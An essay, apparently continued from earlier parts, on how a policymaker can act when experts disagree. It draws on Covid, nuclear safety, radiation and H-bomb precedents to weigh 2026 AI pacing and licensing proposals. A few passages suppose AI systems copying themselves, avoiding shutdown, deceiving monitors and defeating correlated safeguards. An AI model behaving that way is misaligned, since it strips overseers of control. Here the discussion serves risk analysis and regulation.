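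Hallett's harshest criticism concerns delay. "February 2020 was a lost month," she said, according to Arab News' *UK Covid inquiry says thousands of lives could have been saved*. Until mid-March the government planned to use limited measures to keep the wave manageable. Vallance later said that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply such measures with precision, the BBC reports. The government announced voluntary restrictions on March 16 and a mandatory lockdown on March 23. Hallett rejects the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake, according to NEN's *COVID verdict*, but blames earlier inaction for making it necessary. BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* quotes her conclusion that with earlier restrictions it "might have been shorter or not necessary at all".

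The inquiry's summary stated that modeling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* called this wording overconfident. More seriously, it pointed out that the modelers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary restrictions a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of how many deaths the whole response would have prevented if it had started a week sooner, not how many Johnson could have prevented by ordering a lockdown on March 16.

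The inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which also rests on other evidence (Connah, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). Heneghan and Jefferson went further than the regulator, accusing the inquiry of presenting speculation as settled fact (reported in Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They had earlier complained that it never asked why advisers accepted assumptions that proved wrong (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025, *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*). The estimate of 23,000 lives deserves less trust than the headlines suggested. But infections were doubling every few days in March 2020, so a week's delay probably caused many deaths.

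### Deciding about AI in stages

People in each AI camp can cite a precedent that supports their view. To a skeptic, the break-in at Hugging Face may look like the Fort Dix outbreak, which was alarming but didn't lead to a pandemic. To someone in the concerned camp, it may look like the first weeks of 2020. The minister can't be sure which is right, but she can ask how fast the danger is growing compared with how fast she could respond, which is what distinguished the two cases. In 1976 the virus had stopped spreading, so waiting did little harm, whereas in March 2020 each week of waiting made the problem several times larger.

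She could also do the equivalent of making the vaccine without injecting it. Parliament could pass a licensing law now, and the government could hire inspectors and develop tests, but companies would need licenses only after a specified event, such as a finding by independent evaluators that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would only be agreeing to a requirement they don't expect to take effect, and the concerned camp would get a government ready to act.

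The trigger has to come early enough for licensing to start before a dangerous ability reaches an unsafe level. If the ability doubles every six months and licensing takes a year to start, the ability will quadruple between the trigger and the first license, so a policymaker would have to set the trigger at a quarter of the level she considers unsafe. She would also need a reliable way to measure the ability, which British officials lacked for infections in early 2020 and AI researchers mostly lack now. If she can't measure it, she should set the trigger lower still or start licensing the most powerful systems immediately.

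Restrictions can themselves do great harm, and Britain's advisers paid too little attention to this. Starmer (2025), then prime minister, told Parliament that the inquiry had found their advice "lacking proper economic and social modelling". The minister should therefore ask people who don't work on AI risk to estimate the economic and social harm a license would do, before she needs the estimates. She should also publish the conditions for ending the license, so that a later government can repeal it without having to admit that it was a mistake.

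Companies can also release AI models in stages. A company can still withdraw a new model that a few hundred testers are using through its own servers, but not one it has published for anyone to download. Even a minister who thinks the skeptics are probably right has good reason to require the limited release first, because the company loses only a few months if the skeptics are right.

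## How nuclear policy handled split expert opinion

Flu returns often enough for experts to learn from earlier outbreaks, but American officials assessing the risk of a nuclear disaster in the early 1970s had no earlier disasters to count. Commercial reactors of the type they were licensing had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) without a fuel meltdown. From that record alone, officials could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that meltdowns happened less often than about once every 67 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors they expected by 1980, there could still have been more than one meltdown a year.

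### The odds of a meltdown

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, to find a better estimate. His team calculated it from the failure rates of parts. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backward from a system's failure to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the combination will melt the core once in 100,000 years.

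The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975 and published the *Reactor Safety Study* that October. Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of all the paths to a meltdown and got one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. They calculated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 people, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so. They wrote in notes under the graphs that the probabilities might be five times too high or too low.

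After Congressman Morris Udall questioned Rasmussen's study, especially its summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated margin of error was too small. Some of Rasmussen's assumptions exaggerated the danger. For example, his team did not account for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as operators had done during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

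Other assumptions understated the risk, perhaps including those about failures with a common cause. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, they will fail together once in a million attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, they will fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often.

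The reviewers still considered the method sound. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he wasn't sure anyone could use it to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. For cases with too little data, the group recommended using the trees to map how accidents could unfold and stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify" the rest.

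On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. In the policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it also stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Its staff could still use the study to compare designs and rank types of accident.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) how the accident restored the credibility of Rasmussen's work, which had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect these findings. The most useful part of Rasmussen's study was therefore its ranking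 of dangers, which didn't depend on getting the total right.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* found that Rasmussen's estimate of the meltdown rate was most likely too high by a factor of 12, which would mean one meltdown in 240,000 reactor-years. The accident at Three Mile Island is evidence against this lower rate. If American reactors had run for about 450 reactor-years by then, the chance of at least one meltdown was about 2 percent at Rasmussen's rate and 0.2 percent at the lower one. One accident can't establish a rate, but anyone who had thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should have favored Rasmussen's by about 12 to 1 afterward.

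Near misses gave regulators more evidence. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists describes a 1982 NRC review of 19,400 reports of events at nuclear plants between 1969 and 1979. The review identified 169 events as possible first steps toward a severe accident and 52 as significant, with Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. AI regulators could build a similar record if companies had to report every case of a system getting around a safeguard, including the harmless ones.

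### One expert and the average

The next dispute was about earthquakes. Nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains must withstand strong earthquakes, but such earthquakes are so rare there that geologists disagree about where and how often to expect them. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), working for the industry, each consulted experts and calculated the earthquake hazard at most of these plants.

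*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the means of the Livermore and EPRI studies differed significantly at most sites, while their medians were much closer. Livermore had questioned experts individually, while EPRI had put its earthquake experts in teams and had its own analysts combine models of ground shaking. Nobody fully explained the gap, but one likely reason is that a single very high estimate can dominate a mean. If four experts expect destructive shaking once in 100,000 years and a fifth expects it once in 1,000, the mean frequency is about once in 4,800 years, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96 percent of it.

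The NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy asked a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to find a better method. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had been one of Lewis's reviewers. The committee decided that the main problem was how analysts used experts rather than the geology. It didn't expect experts to agree on one correct interpretation, so it said a study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that the informed technical community would hold if it had done the work itself. These terms roughly mean the best estimate, the values around it that most experts find plausible, and the extremes.

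The procedure gives experts separate roles. A proponent argues for a particular theory, and a resource expert supplies knowledge of, say, a local fault. An evaluator judges all the theories, including their own. An integrator combines the evaluations into a single distribution and takes responsibility for it. The amount of work depends on how important and controversial the question is.

| Level | How the study is done |
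|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reads the literature and estimates the range of views |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts the people who hold those views |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate |
| 4 | A facilitator leads a panel of evaluators and combines their judgments |

At the fourth level, the facilitator chooses the questions that matter most to the result and selects the panel by stated criteria. The facilitator then refines the questions with the panel and trains its members to express uncertainty as probabilities. The experts hear from proponents, challenge one another and answer individually. The facilitator can remove experts who argue only for their own theory. After combining the answers, the facilitator lets the experts respond to the result and documents everything. Outside reviewers should follow the work from the start, when they can still correct it.

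Each expert gives their own estimates and those they think the whole informed community would give. The community estimates help with outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would occur throughout the Northwest. On a panel of five, that opinion would get a fifth of the weight. But if the expert admits that only one colleague in a hundred would agree, the facilitator can give it a hundredth. In the example above, this would change the mean from once in 4,800 years to about once in 50,000 years.

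In the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions*, a review panel liked the idea of a facilitator but found the full procedure expensive and its statistics sometimes more sophisticated than the data justify. The panel also wasn't sure that experts can judge what their whole community thinks. In its 2018 guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks instead for the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". This allows an unpopular theory to count if its arguments are good, but somebody still has to decide which arguments are good enough.

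Giving outliers less weight can also lead decision-makers to dismiss a correct warning. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the company had prepared for waves of about 6 meters. The calculation relied on a government panel's earthquake forecast that other experts disputed, and the company asked for more study. In March 2011, a tsunami close to the calculated height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. Waterproofing the backup generators would have been worthwhile even if the company had thought the forecast was probably wrong.

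The second set of answers is the most useful part of the procedure for the minister. She could ask each adviser what share of informed researchers would accept their estimate. But this wouldn't give her a narrow range, because both camps are too large for her to treat either as a lone outlier and give it a hundredth of the weight.

### The smallest doses of radiation

Experts also disagree about how much harm a small dose of radiation does. Most regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. People typically get a dose of two or three millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural sources.

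In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence was consistent with this model. It estimated that a dose of 100 mSv would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while 42 in 100 would develop cancer from other causes.

The model is hard to check at lower doses. To detect one extra case per 100 people with reasonable confidence, researchers would have to compare about 20,000 exposed people with 20,000 others. At 10 mSv the model predicts one extra case per 1,000, so they would need about 2 million people in each group. At 1 mSv they would need almost 200 million.

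In a 2005 report, the French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine drew a different conclusion from much the same research. They argued that cells repair or eliminate damage more effectively at low doses, so the model probably overstates the risk below 100 mSv, and especially below 10 mSv. They accepted the model as a practical tool for setting safety rules above 10 mSv but objected to using it to predict cancers from smaller doses.

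Part of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. The American committee saw no good reason to abandon the linear model at low doses, while the French academies thought extending it that far was unjustified. The choice matters when many people each get a tiny dose. If a leak gave a million people 1 mSv each, the linear model would predict 100 extra cancers in addition to about 420,000 that would occur anyway. If there is a threshold above 1 mSv, the leak would cause none, and nobody could tell which prediction was right by counting cases.

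Regulators have used the linear no-threshold model as a precautionary default, which lets them set limits while scientists still disagree. More cautious models are available, since some researchers suspect that small doses do more harm than a straight line implies. INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported in 2023 that cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers whose total dose was below about 100 mSv. This is good evidence against a threshold close to 100 mSv, but not against one at 1 or 2 mSv.

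The default also has drawbacks. If every dose does some harm, it always makes sense to ask for a lower one, and American rules require companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". People can also mistake a cautious assumption for a prediction and harm themselves more by avoiding radiation than the radiation would have. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships of evacuation and displacement. Some evacuation was clearly necessary, but many frail patients would probably have been safer staying until staff could move them properly.

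In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider both the model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard, and to consider fixed limits instead. The order called for proposed rules within nine months and final rules by November 23, 2026. New limits might be better or worse policy than the old ones. An order can change which side has to prove its case, but it can't settle how a dose of 1 mSv affects health.

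A minister who adopts a default for AI should therefore state in writing that it is a default. For example, she might treat any system that can copy itself to other computers as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. She shouldn't later cite this rule as evidence that such systems are dangerous, and she should say what evidence would lead her to relax the rule.

### Advice on the hydrogen bomb

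In October 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an urgent program to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The eight advisers who attended the meeting, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, agreed that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but also that the United States shouldn't make that effort.

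The government advisers who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 disagreed about whether the United States should refuse unconditionally. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. If the Soviet Union built one and used it, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and they made American restraint conditional on the response. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

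No rule for pooling probabilities would have helped President Truman, because the advisers already agreed on the one probability they gave him. They disagreed about whether to build the bomb, and "never" and "not unless the Soviets refuse" can't be averaged. People who accepted similar odds of success could also reach opposite conclusions. Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, wanted to build the bomb because he expected the Soviet Union to build one anyway. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

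The advisers' technical forecast proved correct. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Their strategic advice is harder to judge because nobody proposed the pledge. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, Fermi and Rabi's proposal would probably have failed, but it might have failed before the United States committed itself. Neither the test nor Sakharov's opinion bears on whether it is wrong to build a weapon that can only destroy whole cities.

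Truman's advisers served him better than Ford's did in 1976, because they put their disagreement in writing and gave their reasons. One of them, Oppenheimer, lost his security clearance after a 1954 hearing at which officials used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. Advisers who expect such treatment will keep quiet, so a government that wants honest dissent about AI has to protect the people who offer it.

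The minister could likewise ask her advisers to say separately how likely an AI system is to escape control, whether other countries would hold back if hers did, and whether the risk is acceptable. AI researchers have special expertise only on the first question.

### Licensing without failure rates

Rasmussen's team had two advantages that nobody has with AI. They had failure rates for many of the parts, though not enough of them, and a model of accidents that most engineers accepted. A reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, and physicists know what makes fuel melt, so the team could search for every path to that event. But Lewis and colleagues warned that nobody can prove such a search is complete.

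Experts on AI haven't agreed on any intermediate event that every catastrophe would have to involve. Unlike a reactor, an AI model has no pumps or valves with known failure rates, and a company may replace the model before anyone has measured how often it fails. Its safeguards are also unlikely to fail independently, because an AI system may try to defeat them, and one that can deceive one monitor may deceive them all.

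Suppose a company has three safeguards and claims that each fails one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three will fail. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from an ability that defeats all three, the chance is about one in 1,000. The minister shouldn't license a system based on the first figure. She could still require the company to draw the tree, show which failures would matter most and explain why it thinks the safeguards are independent.

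The NRC's 2018 guidance also has a useful rule for when to revisit a hazard study, which new data, models or methods may make obsolete. Analysts first do a small study to see whether the new information would change the result, and start a large one only if it would. A regulator could do the same after each new AI model or serious incident, without reopening the whole dispute every time.

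## AI policy while experts disagree

The minister may never get her two advisers to agree, but she can look for rules that both could accept, or that she wouldn't much regret whichever adviser turned out to be right. Either kind of rule will require reliable evidence about AI systems that change every few months.

### Who assesses the evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest review of that evidence. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report contains no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

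The International AI Safety Report is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that don't work, and governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, if researchers need a year to find out whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, and companies replace their models every four months, the finished study will describe a model three generations old.

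Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes their positions in words, without probabilities. It says AI progress could plausibly slow down by 2030, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically, but not which is most likely. It also reports that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. This is close to what the IPCC's rules would require for a question with limited evidence and low agreement. A minister can learn from the report what the dispute is about, but "some experts" could mean a twentieth of them or half.

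In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under its terms of reference, 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write a yearly summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and present it to a conference of governments. The summary covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, which should help a minister who worries about lost benefits. But the experts may consider only non-military uses, so they can't assess one of the main arguments against slowing down, that it could mean losing a military race.

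The General Assembly appoints the panel, which gives the panel more standing with countries that had no part in the other review but also exposes it to politics. In February 2026 the assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, was one of the two countries that voted against.

Even a yearly review may be too slow. Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

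### Whether evidence has to come first

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that good policy both uses evidence and produces it, so governments can do more than wait. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm after release and make companies disclose more about their safety practices. They also want governments to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, since a company can now cut off their access or sue them.

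Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of calls for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Harms that have happened before are also easier to document. Researchers can count the records left by a biased hiring tool, but a first loss of control leaves no records until it occurs. They compare demands for more proof to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and list 15 things governments could do to find evidence, including registering models, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers.

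The two groups disagree less than their articles' titles suggest, because Bommasani and colleagues also reject using a lack of evidence as an excuse for inaction. Bommasani's co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are worthless for policy, and Dawn Song, who a year later signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development. People in both camps evidently want governments to know more. They still dispute whether a government may impose an expensive restriction before the evidence comes in, and neither article settles that.

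Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer that governments should instead build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. They want governments to fund early-warning systems, help defenders adopt AI and strengthen institutions such as a free press. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. They argue that if only three companies may build such systems, one theft or bad decision can do enormous damage, and everyone else has less practice defending against AI.

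Better cybersecurity helps against both criminals and escaped AI systems, so experts who worry about AI risk should welcome much of the resilience approach. But resilience doesn't help with a disaster that nobody recovers from. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that releasing models openly promotes resilience, since it spreads AI among more companies. A government that relies on open release has to judge the danger correctly beforehand, because nobody can recall a published model.

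### The parts of a conditional rule

The minister could instead write a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Companies already have rules like this. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and these frameworks commonly state what the company will do if a model reaches some dangerous ability. Such a rule needs a trigger that people can measure, a response prepared in advance, someone to judge whether the trigger has occurred, and a condition for ending the response.

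Choosing the trigger is the hardest part of a conditional policy. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. A company would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It is often expressed as perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

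Perplexity is a number that a company can calculate for any model, which is a great advantage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. But loss doesn't capture the effects of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay just within the limit and make its model far more capable in that stage. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A more meaningful trigger, such as "can do most of the work of building its successor", would be harder to game in this way but would leave more room to argue about whether a model had met it.

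The response should be specific enough that officials can start it on the day the trigger is met. A company has an interest in finding that its own model falls short of the trigger, and a campaigner for a ban has the opposite interest. The minister could instead have an agency, or outside evaluators who work inside the company, judge whether a model meets the trigger, and have them publish the test before anyone knows the result.

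People often forget to plan how an agreement to limit AI would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. Finke compares several ways to end an agreement that capped the computing power used to train AI. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but companies could spend the time preparing to race as soon as it ran out. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but if governments asked it for the probability of extinction, its members would face the same dispute that already divides experts. Finke suggests that the council could judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of technical problems set in advance.

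Finke recommends combining these. The agreement would run for a fixed period, during which a new organization, founded at the start, would specify the conditions for relaxing it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a data center for the most advanced AI. Waiting to set the conditions for relaxing the agreement is sensible because nobody now knows which tests would show that AI is safe, but it leaves the hardest decision to people who may be as divided as today's experts.

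### Agreeing on a rule for opposite reasons

Forecasts from the adversarial collaboration on AI risk show what the two camps would be agreeing to. Suppose the trigger is that METR finds AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and the response is the precaution described earlier, which costs 1 unit and reduces a loss of 100 units to 50.

The median skeptic gave the trigger a 1 percent chance of occurring, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent if it did. The precaution would then save 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, so the skeptic would still expect a net loss of half a unit from taking it. But for the skeptic, agreeing to the rule today has an expected loss of only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 units, compared with about 0.94 units for taking the precaution immediately.

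Yael, the concerned participant, would put the risk at 30.5 percent after such a finding and 19.4 percent without one. Yael's present estimate of 22.9 percent therefore implies about a 31.5 percent chance of the finding. If the precaution works just as well when it starts late, the rule is worth 0.315 × (0.305 × 50 − 1), or about 4.5 units, to Yael. An immediate precaution would be worth about 10.5 units.

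Yael gets a little under half of what an immediate precaution would offer and the skeptic gives up almost nothing, so both could reasonably sign. But the trigger wouldn't change either one's opinion of the policy. Yael would want the precaution even if METR found nothing, because 19.4 percent is far above the 2 percent at which it becomes worthwhile, and the skeptic would oppose it whatever METR found. Yael will therefore try to move the trigger to something that has nearly happened already, and the skeptic will try to move it to something that probably never will. Once the result is in, whoever loses the bet will have a motive to dispute it.

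### From asking for tools to asking for a speed limit

The 2026 debate over "pacing" AI tested these ideas. In July, 1,171 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for the tools to slow AI down but did not call for a slowdown.

People signed for different reasons. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Amodei and Pachocki also signed. Only a request that postponed the decision could have attracted all of them.

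In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people still didn't know what pacing meant or how it would work. This vagueness allowed opponents to accuse supporters of wanting things they didn't want, and allowed supporters to promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei called for slower AI progress so that safety work could catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei outlined a law to slow progress. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarizes the steps Anthropic is taking on its own and Amodei's plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

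| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic has started |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Require one whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security work |
| Testing and auditing | Have the government or licensed outsiders test models, and let the government block unsafe ones | Pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
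| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access of employees | Working with such evaluators |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Waiting 14 days |
| Pacing | Block models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety | Delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks |

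The speed limit is a conditional rule that imposes a wait when a model has "significantly greater capabilities". The wait ends automatically unless an agency extends it. It gives evaluators time to study the model before it helps build something harder to study. The rule can be applied without estimating the probability of extinction, though someone has to decide what counts as "significantly greater".

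Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new law.

### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the September proposal the day after Amodei published it. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he said the people raising alarms were talking about "things that won't happen", and that America should protect its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins." In his first reason he agrees with the skeptics, but someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could still accept the second if they feared a Chinese victory more.

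The strength of the second reason depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. As the next part of the debate shows, a 60-to-90-day wait might delay very advanced AI by three and a half to five months. If China carried on at its present speed, America would lose half to 70 percent of its lead. That is a large loss, but America would still be ahead. If it paused alone for a year, it would no longer be ahead.

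David Sacks, who shaped the administration's policy on AI, told Amodei in September that the companies were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks preferred product liability to a system of government approval. Liability is also a conditional rule, triggered by actual harm. It costs a company nothing if its AI is safe, and nobody has to predict whether the AI will cause harm. But it deters a company only up to the value of its assets. A firm worth $1 trillion that risks doing $10 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, and no court would exist to enforce liability after an extinction.

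Telling companies to slow down on their own also ignores why they haven't. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down but fears losing customers and investors if it goes first. Rivals that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that the companies had asked Congress for a bill to deal with this.

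The administration chose a voluntary agreement. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, on September 29 company leaders at the White House accepted internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and officials were considering whether to make the terms legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

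*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks went further after Amodei's November plan, calling it "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He meant that a company was seeking rules that would serve its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but also distrusts Amodei's position. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

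The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. The plan would exempt small companies, and a wait before using a new model would most disadvantage whoever has the best model. Licensed testing is more likely to lead to capture, because most of the few people able to write the tests work for the companies or hope to. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the plan to hurt the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

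Even a justified suspicion of Amodei's motives is only higher-order evidence. It doesn't make the waiting period a bad idea, and it doesn't apply to people who support similar rules but own no shares in the company.

People who want AI to advance quickly may still have reason to support slowing it down. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". For example, suppose careless development brings a one-in-five chance of an accident so bad that governments ban further work for three years. The expected delay is about seven months. If a waiting period prevented the accident and delayed progress by only four months, an enthusiast who thought extinction impossible should still support it.

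### The case for a longer delay

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and considers the waiting period promising. But Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that even if the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by two or three days.

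Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, with 37 days' delay from a 14-day wait. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy "an extra year or two". Each day of a 60-day wait buys about 2.1 days of delay, so at that rate a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months. (The agreement between the two estimates adds little, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.)

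Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. America's lead is much shorter than that, so America would have to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Axios' *First look* describes a version in which the two countries would verify each other's restraint and delay superintelligence until 2040.

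Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI industry to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 is not enough and that Amodei is now offering something more like 85. Stopping is plainly right if the driver knows the canyon is close, but skeptics doubt that AI poses such a danger, and they would point out that stopping would delay help for people who urgently need it.

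### What each proposal takes for granted

No policy is neutral between the camps, but some ask much more of the minister's judgment than others.

| Proposal | Immediate cost | What it leaves open | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools for slowing down | Small | Whether to use them | A slowdown might someday be worthwhile |
| Risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Moderate, mostly for companies | Almost any later policy | Evaluators can recognize danger when they see it |
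| Wait of 60 to 90 days | A few months of progress and much of America's lead | Longer waits, or repeal | AI research by AI could soon become dangerous |
| Voluntary accord and liability | Small | Later rules, unless an irreversible disaster comes first | Companies will restrain themselves, or people can recover from any harm |
| Pause, then negotiate with China | Large | Building superintelligence later | The danger is great and near, and China might agree |

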